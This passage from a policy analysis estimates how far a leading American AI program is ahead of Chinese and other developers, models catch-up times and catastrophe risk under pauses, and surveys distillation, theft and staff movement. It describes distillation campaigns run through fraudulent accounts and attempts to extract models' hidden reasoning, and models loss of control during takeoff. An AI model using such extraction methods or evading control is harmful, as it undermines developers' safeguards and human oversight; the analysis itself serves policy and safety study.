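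A wider gap gives the program more time only if outsiders have not sped up too. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. If the two Chinese companies stayed on their own trends, both would match Mythos Preview in late December, just over five months after the release of Kimi K3. The trend for the best Chinese models as a group pointed to March 2027, almost eight months after that release. Kimi K3 was about five months behind when it came out, so the projected catch-up time, which is what matters for a pause, was either close to that calendar lag or a few months longer.

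These forecasts assume steady progress, but progress tends to come in jumps. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which an American laboratory makes a breakthrough and pulls ahead, and then others work out how it did so. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues regard as the start of the era of useful agents. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but there have been only three eras, and the result depends on which model starts each one. Measured from GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, the latest catch-up took six months. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. Still, a program that measured its lead just after a breakthrough would probably overestimate how long the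 lead would last.

### Other yardsticks

Computing power is the easiest thing to observe from outside, because large data centers are hard to hide, but it is a poor measure of what a rival can do today. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a ninetieth of the computing power that xAI had used for Grok 4 half a year earlier, and K2.5 scored slightly higher on ECI. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but even a large error would leave a large difference. Computing power is more useful as an early warning, because a rival building enough data centers to train and run much larger models may soon improve faster than its past releases suggest.

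The cost of a given ability matters because a rival with a cheaper model can run more copies of it. On tasks that both models could reliably solve, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28 cents, a ratio of about 45 to 1. CAISI found a much smaller gap when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. Most of AISI's ratio therefore probably reflects the high price of an older flagship model, and American laboratories can offer cheap models too.

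A third measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, judged by how long they take a person. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that the best models complete half the time doubles about every four months. At that rate, a follower six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, a follower with the same lag could handle tasks only an eighth as long. Long tasks also seem to separate models better than short ones. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks and almost seven months behind on its simulated network attacks. AISI regards the second figure as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and building more is expensive.

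A program deciding whether to pause should pay most attention to how well the nearest outsider's AI can do AI research, because that largely determines how fast the outsider will improve during the pause. General indexes combine this ability with many that matter less, such as answering science questions or designing web pages. Kimi K3 is a reason for concern because it matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level code that makes AI experiments run efficiently on graphics processors, even though it was months behind overall.

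Such tests should use long tasks that the developers have never seen, and the program should run the models on its own hardware. It should also report a range for its lead. In November, Epoch AI began publishing the probability that one model is better than another. For example, Epoch gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The program could likewise estimate the probability that any outside developer is within three months of it. A 10% chance might be acceptable for a two-week pause but not for a six-month one.

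### Rivals who hide their best models

The program can test only the models it can obtain. At present it could obtain most Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights, but that will change if, as Anthropic says, those developers are starting to keep their best models private. EconoTimes has reported on a document, attributed to DeepSeek, that sorts new models into three release tiers according to how they compare with the best open-weight models and the global leaders.

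A published model may also be weaker than the one its developer uses. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. This was responsible, but anyone who tests the public version will underestimate what Moonshot can build.

The program would know exactly when it finished its own models but would have to guess when a foreign laboratory finished its models, so it could overestimate its lead. Suppose the program finishes training a model in January and a foreign laboratory releases an equally good one in September. The lag appears to be eight months, but if the foreign laboratory finished its model in June and kept it for internal research, the lag was only five. OpenAI held back GPT-4 for seven months, which gives some idea of how large the error could be.

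Computing power sets a rough limit on what a rival could be hiding. Epoch AI tracks imports of AI chips by country and has studied one of China's largest data centers, and intelligence agencies could presumably learn more from electricity use, purchases and staff. A laboratory with only enough chips for one large training run a year probably would not have three secret generations of models. The limit is rough because a better training method can achieve the same result with far fewer chips, and a secret method is hard to detect.

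A rival's released models therefore give a lower bound on what it can do, and its chips suggest an upper bound. A cautious program would assume the rival is near the upper bound, but the wider the range, the more of its real lead the program would have to leave unused. If tests showed that the rival was eight months behind, but it might be hiding three months of progress, the program could count on a lead of only five months.

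Domestic outsiders should be easier to measure than foreign ones. The government could require them to report their training runs and let evaluators test unreleased models. CAISI has already tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the general public, so such testing seems practical when a company cooperates. Foreign laboratories would have little reason to report their runs or allow testing unless their governments wanted the program to know how far ahead it was.

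## How quickly outsiders catch up when the leader slows

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The catch-up estimate is longer because Chinese developers get much of their progress from American work. They train models on the outputs of American models (distillation) and use algorithms that American laboratories discovered. If the Americans stopped, there would soon be little new to copy. The group added that the United States would not have to commit to a full year's halt in advance, because it could speed up again if China were about to take the lead.

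In a forum post from 1 December, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) similarly divide Chinese capabilities into "homegrown" ones, which come from domestic computing power, talent and data, and those derived from the United States. They count smuggled chips, distillation and espionage as American-derived. But smuggled chips would keep working during an American pause, while distillation would eventually stop producing gains. A program planning a pause needs to know which sources of progress would continue during it, wherever they came from.

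The one-year figure is a judgment, and the AI Futures Project did not publish a calculation behind it. An economist at Texas A&M University has since worked out what the figure implies.

### How six months becomes twelve

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower who is some way behind. The follower's speed is

$$a + \delta G$$

Here $a$ is the follower's own research, $G$ is the capability gap, and $\delta$ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion is progress the follower gets from the leader's work, and it is fastest when the gap is wide because there is more to copy.

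Take the earlier example of a follower who is 12 points and six months behind, with both sides gaining two points a month. Suppose the follower's own research supplies 0.4 of its two points and diffusion supplies the other 1.6, which is about 13% of the gap. If the leader now halts, the follower slows down as it approaches:

| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap (points) | Follower's speed (points a month) |
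|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.4 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the rest. It averages one point a month over the year, half its former speed, so it takes twice as long as the leader did to cover the same distance.

Gan derives the general result as follows.

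1. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed, so $dG/dt = -(a + \delta G)$.
2. If the gap at the halt was $G_0$, then after $t$ months it is $G(t) = (G_0 + a/\delta)e^{-\delta t} - a/\delta$.
3. Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

$$T^* = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

4. The ratio $u$ compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its calendar lag was $G_0/(a+\delta G_0)$, and dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

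$$\frac{T^*}{\text{calendar lag}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

With no diffusion, this ratio is 1, and outsiders who are six months behind take six months to catch up. When $u$ is about 3.9, as in the example, the ratio is 2, and the same lag takes them twelve months to close.

Gan then works backward from the AI Futures Project's figures. If China would need 12 months to catch up, a four-month lag implies that diffusion supplies 94% of its progress, a six-month lag implies 80%, and an eight-month lag implies 58%. Nobody has measured that share, so the model can't be used to confirm the one-year estimate, only to calculate how much China would have to depend on American work for the estimate to be right. If the lag were six months but diffusion supplied only 58%, China would catch up in nine months.

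The same paper has a more detailed version of its model in which progress accelerates. Computing power doubles every six months, better models speed up research, and a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months but reaches its halfway point only after about 15. Gan fitted this version to a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. With that fit, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

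### The lead needed for a longer pause

Gan starts with a lead and calculates how long a pause it allows. A program would want to do the reverse, and although the paper does not do so, the algebra is short. To have a catch-up time of $T$ months, the leader needs a gap of

$$G_0 = \frac{a}{\delta}\left(e^{\delta T}-1\right)$$

The next table applies this formula to the 12-point example, keeping $a$ and $\delta$ fixed.

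| Catch-up time wanted | Gap needed (points) | Multiple of the 12-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 0.3 |
| 12 months | 12 | 1 |
| 15 months | 19 | 1.6 |
| 18 months | 30 | 2.5 |
| 24 months | 71 | 5.9 |

Doubling the pause from 12 to 24 months therefore requires a gap about six times as wide. Most of the extra distance adds little time, because a follower that is far behind has a lot to copy and closes the gap quickly at first.

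Doubling the pause would probably require a gap less than six times as large. At a gap of 71 points, the follower would gain almost ten points a month, about five times as fast as the leader was moving before it stopped. A laboratory with far fewer chips probably could not absorb the leader's work at that rate. With no diffusion, doubling the pause would only require doubling the gap, so the true multiple is likely between two and six.

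The formulas also suggest that a calendar lag is a poor guide to how long a program can pause. While both sides move at the same steady speed, the lag cannot exceed $1/\delta$, or about 7.5 months in the example, however wide the capability gap becomes. A five-month lag corresponds to a catch-up time of about eight months, a six-month lag to about 12 months, and a seven-month lag to about 20 months. Published estimates of the Chinese lag differ by several months, so they are far too imprecise to show how long a program can pause.

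By the same reasoning, Anthropic's hope of locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months looks ambitious. A steady 12-month lead requires diffusion to close less than about 8% of the gap each month, and a steady 24-month lead requires less than about 4%. Diffusion would therefore have to slow from the example's 13% by more than a third for the shorter lead and more than two thirds for the longer one. Anthropic wants a crackdown on distillation, so its target is consistent with the model, but the crackdown would have to be very effective.

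### What has to fit inside the catch-up time

A program could not spend its whole catch-up time on a pause. It would need some time to notice that a rival was gaining faster than expected, and more time to move its staff and computing power back to capability research. It would also need a margin in case it had misjudged the gap. For a program that pauses alone, with its rivals advancing throughout, the requirement is roughly

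$$\text{pause} + \text{delay in noticing} + \text{time to restart} + \text{margin for error} < \text{catch-up time}$$

Suppose the program believes it has the 12-point gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the example, but a foreign laboratory is hiding three months of progress, worth six points at two points a month. The laboratory would have needed almost four months to gain those points after the halt, so the real catch-up time is about eight months. If the program takes two months to notice a rival's progress and one month to restart, it can safely pause for about five months.

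To pause for a full year with the same allowances, the program would need a real catch-up time of 15 months, which requires a real gap of 19 points. Because outsiders may have six points of hidden progress, the apparent gap would have to be 25 points, about twice what the program appeared to have.

The United States could speed up again if China got too close, as the AI Futures Project suggests, but only if American officials had recent information about Chinese models and acted on it quickly. The program would have even less time to respond to an American company left out of the merger. If that company were two months behind, as Meta was in the spring of 2026, and needed twice that long to catch up, the program would have four months, and noticing the company's progress and speeding up again would take three of them.

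### Going slowly without stopping

A leader that slows down but keeps moving continues to produce work for the follower to copy, but it also continues to move away. If the leader's speed is $\nu$, the gap settles at

$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}$$

The follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the 12-point example, if the leader slowed from two points a month to one, the gap would shrink to about 4.5 points and stay there. The follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to just under seven. The leader could then continue at half speed indefinitely, at least in this simple version, and keep that much time in reserve. If it slowed to 0.4 points a month, it would stay barely ahead and have almost no reserve.

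In the accelerating version, Gan finds that the leader could keep its lead while using only about 0.86% of its computing power for capability research, instead of the usual 50%. At 0.85%, takeoff would last 47 months, and the follower would catch up just as it ended. At 0.5%, the follower could overtake the leader after about 20 months.

These limits are so low because Gan's follower is weak. At the same capability level, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. In the model, quadrupling the computing power for research doubles its speed, so the leader could match the follower's own research speed with 1.7% of its usual research computing power.

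*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese laboratory would then do research at 53% of the American speed, four times Gan's figure. To match that pace, the American laboratory would need about 29% of its usual research computing power. Parrack still thinks a slowdown is feasible, because the United States could keep up with China using a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. That seems right for a moderate slowdown, but Parrack's figures leave much less room for a near-stop than Gan's do.

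The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. Gan tested versions of several rules that the AI Futures Project had proposed, with the follower racing at full speed throughout. The risk in the table is the chance that either side causes a catastrophic failure or loses control of AI during takeoff. Gan assumes that the danger ends when one side finishes takeoff.

| What the leader does | Risk of catastrophe |
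|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Slows down to stay under a monthly risk limit | 97% |
| Does AI research only with older models | 87% |
| Puts 5% of computing power into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all computing power to customers | 71% |

The risk limit and the older-models rule make the leader's own models safer. Without a follower, they would lower the risk from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively. But both slow the leader mostly late in takeoff, when the follower can catch up with very capable and less safe models of its own. The AI Futures Project had preferred a risk limit to fixed shares of computing power, partly because months late in takeoff are worth more. Gan's results suggest this preference is sound only if the program has no close rival. If it has one, it would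 do better to take its extra time near the start of takeoff.

The last two rows differ only in what the leader does during the pause. A leader that pauses without doing safety research loses its lead and reduces the risk by only nine percentage points. A leader that raised its safety share to 25% at the expense of its customers would reduce the risk to 57%, even without slowing down.

### Rivals with more computing power

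A six-month lead is much less secure against a follower that does most of its own research. Gan compares followers that were all six months behind and keeping pace when the leader stopped, except that the one in the last row has the leader's full research capacity.

| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months |
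| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | none | 6.0 months |
| 100% | none | 4.4 months |

The follower in the last row has as much computing power as the leader and catches up in less time than its lag. It can repeat the leader's research faster because it now has more computing power than the leader had when doing that research.

Parrack's estimate of 53% falls between the third and fourth rows and would give a catch-up time of about seven months. It covers only computing power, and Chinese laboratories may have other disadvantages, such as worse data, that would slow their research further. But Gan derived the 13% from the AI Futures Project's one-year estimate, so it isn't independent evidence that catching up would take a year. Seven months to a year seems a fairer range for a Chinese follower six months behind.

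China could also strengthen its position by pooling its chips. Parrack puts the American advantage in total AI computing power at about nine to one. In an earlier essay, the AI Futures Project put the US share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 at 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of five to one. If quadrupling computing power doubles research speed, as Gan assumes, a single Chinese project would move at 33% of the speed of a single American one with a nine-to-one ratio, and at 45% with a five-to-one ratio. Starting six months behind, it would catch up in seven to nine months.

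For a follower who copies nothing, Gan gives the catch-up time at the start of a pause as

$$T = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left[1 + \frac{1-e^{-\gamma L}}{\kappa}\right]$$

where $L$ is the lag in months, $\kappa$ is the follower's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's, and $\gamma$ is the growth rate of that capacity, which doubles every year. Solving for $L$ shows what lead would allow a 12-month pause. Against a follower with a quarter of the leader's computing power, it is 12 months. Against one with half, it is 21 months. Against an equal, no lead is long enough. When research capacity doubles every year, the coming year brings as much research as all the years before it combined, so an equal rival could repeat everything the leader had ever done within 12 months.

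No other program is likely to match a merged American program in 2027. Still, the calculation suggests that a lead in computing power may be worth more than a lead in months, and Parrack holds the same view.

### If the outsiders pause too

A program might use its lead to negotiate a joint pause with China instead of pausing alone. Neither side would then gain on the other, but the leader would need enough time to respond if the follower secretly resumed work. The time available shrinks even if both sides comply, because they keep building data centers. In Gan's model, a follower that cheated on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. After a year of compliance, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

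Gan also models whether governments would accept such an agreement. Each government gets 2.5 units of value from a joint pause, 1.0 from a race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. A cheater who is caught in time ends up in a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, since $0.32 \times 1.0 + 0.68 \times 3.2 \approx 2.5$. As the time to respond shrinks, that level of detection takes more inspections, until the inspections cost more than either side gains from the agreement.

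With Gan's chosen values, this happens after about 19 months, when the response time has fallen to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections would extend the agreement to almost 32 months. If the follower verifiably matched the leader's safety research, the agreement would last more than 25 months, because a safer joint pause is worth more to both sides. Deterring a follower six months behind but with equal computing power would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no agreement would be possible at the original inspection cost.

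These dates are illustrative because, as Gan acknowledges, no evidence guides the values governments place on survival and control. Few governments would also accept a detection rate of 32%, which leaves a cheater with a 68% chance of success, even if cheating seemed to leave the cheater worse off on average. The broader and more useful result is that a wide lead and slow-growing rivals make a joint pause easier to police, so a program can keep its lead while negotiating.

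### How much policy could lengthen the catch-up time

A government could also slow the follower. The table shows Gan's results for a follower who would otherwise need 12 months. The risk figures are for a leader that pauses as long as it can without losing the lead.

| Change | Catch-up time | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 months | 24% |
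| Cut the follower's own research speed by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Halve diffusion | 14.9 months | 18% |

Even halving the spread of the leader's advances to outsiders adds only about three months to the time they need to catch up. The gain is small because a halted leader already gives them less and less to copy. Restricting that spread earlier would probably help more, since the lead could grow before the pause began.

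In the simple version of the model, which measure works better depends on the calendar lag and the catch-up time. For small changes, cutting the follower's own research by 1% adds 1% of the lag to the catch-up time, while cutting diffusion by 1% adds 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. With a lag of four months and the same catch-up time, cutting diffusion would be twice as effective as cutting research. Gan doesn't cover the cost or feasibility of each measure, which depends on how the outsiders get the leader's work.

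The model also assumes gradual diffusion, although a rival who stole the program's best AI could close the gap overnight. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" while such a theft is possible. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down while rushing to improve security might leave the United States with a larger lead once AI becomes superhuman. If so, the security work should come early in the pause, because a theft in the second month of a twelve-month pause would waste the remaining ten months.

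### Whether finishing first is enough

The risk figures so far assume that the first side to finish takeoff ends the danger from both. Gan suggests the winner might do this through a "defensive intervention". The program would have to use its AI to stop outsiders from completing dangerous systems or to protect the world from them. If it could do neither, the follower would continue its own takeoff, and the results would be very different.

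| What the leader does | Risk if the first finisher ends the danger | Risk if both sides run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Puts 5% into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Puts 0.85% into capability research and 25% into safety | 67% | 67% |

When winning no longer ends the danger, a 12-month pause goes from the best of these options to nearly the worst. It makes the program's own models much safer but does little for the safety of the follower's models. Gan assumes the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the speed. The very slow option, previously poor, becomes the best because a slower leader gives the follower less to copy. The follower then takes longer to finish and has more time for safety research.

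Sharing safety research would help more than any of these changes in pace. If both sides run to completion and the follower learns about safety at the leader's normal rate, the risk after a 12-month pause falls from 94% to 62%. If the follower instead keeps its slower program but adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 47%. A secretive program might therefore keep its lead but lose most of the benefit. It would do better to publish any safety method that did not also help outsiders build more capable models.

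The truth is probably between the two columns. A program with AI better than top experts could do much to defend against weaker systems, but it might not be able to stop a nuclear-armed state from building its own, and trying could start a war. A plan that relies on the 29% figure needs to specify what the program would do once it won.

### Which results depend on the assumptions

The 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk at full speed, the follower's lag and the one-year catch-up time all come from the AI Futures Project. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a companion paper on competing laboratories, Gan (2026) describes the targets taken from the group as judgments. Gan also made assumptions about how fast computing power grows, how much it speeds up research, and how quickly the follower learns about safety. Another assumption is that three quarters of the danger lies in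 the second half of the capability range, which a full-speed takeoff crosses in about three months.

The risk percentages are sensitive to these choices, and the advice to pause early depends on takeoff being fast. If a full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months, the best 12-month pause would begin almost 15 months into takeoff instead of at the start, and it would leave a 49% risk instead of 29%.

The results about time are more robust. With a 36-month takeoff, two years of joint pausing still reduce the catch-up time from 12 months to 5.8, almost the same as before. Catch-up time exceeds the calendar lag whenever a follower that was keeping pace relied mainly on copying. Growing computing power shortens catch-up time at every takeoff speed Gan tried. The finding that extra months require a much larger lead is less certain, because it depends on diffusion staying proportional to the gap even when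 the gap is very wide.

The most important thing to measure is how fast the follower could advance by itself. Raising its own research speed from 13% of the leader's to 100% cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4, a much larger change than any policy in Gan's comparison would produce. One way to estimate that speed would be to track Chinese progress when American laboratories keep a strong model private or block distillation. If Chinese developers barely slowed, the program should plan on a catch-up time close to the calendar lag.

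## The routes by which outsiders catch up

Outside developers learn from a leader by training on its models' answers, reading its papers, stealing its files or hiring its staff. They also benefit as better methods make a given level of AI capability cheaper to reach.

### Distillation from models on sale

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank paper on Chinese developers' use of distillation, describes four ways a stronger model can help a weaker one. The stronger model can write new training examples, show how it reasons through a problem, remove errors from existing data, or grade the weaker model's attempts. Grading is especially valuable for large jobs, such as converting a whole program to another programming language, because only a capable model can check whether the attempt worked.

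American companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but Chinese developers can still buy access through resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

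The reported numbers have grown since. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks that spring. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarizes a September disclosure that attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation.

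OpenAI has made similar charges. The Taipei Times (2026) quotes a February memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July, probably too late to have contributed much to Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced that month.

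Developers have reason to hide their models' full reasoning from customers. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on a stronger model's full reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The first generally scored much higher on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI also said it was banning thousands of linked accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands.

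### How much distillation explains

Experts disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies and calls distillation the "core" of their AI strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much their models gained from it. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, which is puzzling because OpenAI released GPT-5 months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

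In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to train its model Olmo 3.

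Lambert still doesn't consider distillation crucial. Training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. A follower has to generate those attempts with its own model and chips. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the startup Zyphra, makes the same point. Zyphra distills from other models because this is far cheaper than paying human experts, but it uses distillation mostly to prepare its models for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains.

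Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, on weak evidence, that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for broad abilities several-fold. That would offset part of a tenfold disadvantage but probably not all of it. Helen Toner similarly said in April, in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies could follow so closely.

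The only estimate in months comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that published proposals in August 2026 for extending the American lead. It puts the lead at about eight months and cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven more. The seven-month figure is probably high, because the companies behind such estimates want the government to protect them from distillation.

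According to CNAS, properly testing how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data. The history of the gap doesn't settle the question either. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widening to 9 by November. Anthropic disclosed the largest known distillation campaigns against its models after that, so more distillation has not simply meant a smaller gap. But the gap might have widened further without distillation.

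Distillation helps large foreign laboratories most, because a small model trained on a large model's outputs cannot match all of the large model's abilities. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A startup with few chips can therefore copy a narrow skill much more easily than a leading model's full range of abilities.

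A merged program could look for suspicious patterns across all its models at once. Today each company sees only the requests that reach its own servers, and Anthropic may not see customers who use Claude through a cloud provider. The program could also check customers' identities, hide more of its models' reasoning and, as the three agencies recommend, subtly alter its answers to suspected distillers. But these measures would sometimes catch legitimate customers. Lambert doubts that any company can block distillation completely while it sells access to its models, and he expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect.

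### Papers and open weights

A follower can often reconstruct an advance from a paper, from a product or just from knowing it is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. After OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model, several laboratories followed with their own within months, some using several times less computing power.

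Epoch AI doubts that this route favors followers much. Leading laboratories also read their rivals' papers, and a follower still needs time to find out what works and train a new model. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would hardly do if copying made the experiments unnecessary. A secretive program could benefit more than outsiders, because it could use everything they published without publishing its own work.

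Once a Chinese company has distilled an American model and released the result as an open-weight model, anyone can distill from the copy. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* notes that developers now use strong open-weight models as teachers, so they don't need access to Claude or GPT. American startups may benefit most. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that a Western laboratory could legally learn from Moonshot's Kimi when it built a model called Inkling, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit similar use of their own models. An ability that a Chinese company took from one American laboratory can therefore legally reach another American company.

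The program could forbid American companies, but not foreign ones, to use such models. An open-weight teacher mostly helps developers whose own models are weaker, so it does little for the nearest outsider. During a long pause, however, it could bring many more developers up to that outsider's level, and any of them might then find a way past it.

### Stolen weights and research secrets

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities, but a thief who takes its weights gets all of them. According to Toner, the weights of a leading model probably fill a file of several terabytes. A rival with that file can run, modify and build on the model without the original team, the months of research or the cost of training. A useful research secret is much smaller, perhaps only a sentence long, and an attacker could find it in an internal document or chat.

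Toner lists several known thefts. In 2023, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories. None of these thefts involved the weights of a leading model, though a successful theft of weights might go unnoticed.

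IFP believes that well-resourced, state-backed attackers can already steal weights and that AI companies can't stop them. Theft therefore mainly helps foreign laboratories backed by a government. It wouldn't immediately make them equal to the program, because a country with a tenth of America's computing power could run far fewer copies of the stolen model for research.

The program could move its best models into a much more secure data center. IFP recommends that the government build a prototype, and cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small facility and $277–345 million for a larger one. Both are small next to the tens of billions of dollars that a leading laboratory's data center can cost. But the estimates cover only facilities for running finished models, and the program would also have to protect its training runs and the researchers' everyday work.

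Some safety rules would also make models harder to steal. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the security needed to keep a dangerous AI inside a data center also keeps spies out. California's AI safety law, SB 53, already requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased weights.

Poor security is also why the AI Futures Project argues that slowing down might increase the lead. Suppose the program could build a superhuman model in 12 months at full speed but needed 15 months to secure its weights. If it raced, China could steal the model in month 12 and erase the lead. If it took 18 months instead, the weights would be safe when the model was ready. Even if China had cut a six-month lead to three in the meantime, the program would still be three months ahead.

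This works only if the program finishes the security work in time. If the work took 24 months, the program would lose half its lead and China could still steal the model. China could also steal weaker models in the meantime, although they would be worth less. The AI Futures Project presents the larger lead as a possibility, and it seems most likely if the program has a definite security plan with a completion date.

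### People who change employers

Researchers take what they know when they leave, including which experiments failed. Toner describes this as a common way for secrets to move between companies and countries. Nobody has estimated how many months it saves a follower, but the effect can be large. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which now leads OpenAI on some measures.

Researchers move toward the leading developers as well as away from them. Epoch AI notes that researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI, and leave universities for laboratories with more computing power. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns roughly $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. American startups therefore probably gain more from departures than Chinese laboratories do.

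A pause would make researchers' departures more damaging. Normally, a departing researcher's knowledge soon becomes outdated because the leader keeps improving its methods. If the program stopped capability research, someone who left six months later would still know its latest methods. People who had joined to build more powerful AI might also be especially inclined to leave.

The program could pay well, limit how many people know the most important secrets, and make staff wait before joining a competitor. It could also classify its research, so that sharing it would be a crime. But security rules that kept out Chinese researchers would probably send some of them to China's laboratories, where they would speed up Chinese research.

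### The falling cost of a given ability

Even if nothing leaked, outsiders would find it cheaper to reach the program's present level as algorithms and chips improved. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the access effect: more developers can afford to reach a given level. It also describes a performance effect, in which each developer can get further with the computing power it already has. The developer with the most computing power therefore tends to reach new abilities first, even as others become able to afford the earlier ones.

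A halted leader gives up the performance effect while its followers still benefit from both. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the computing power that the leader used for its last model would need a little over two years to match that model. If the developer's computing power also doubled every year, it would need about 16 months:

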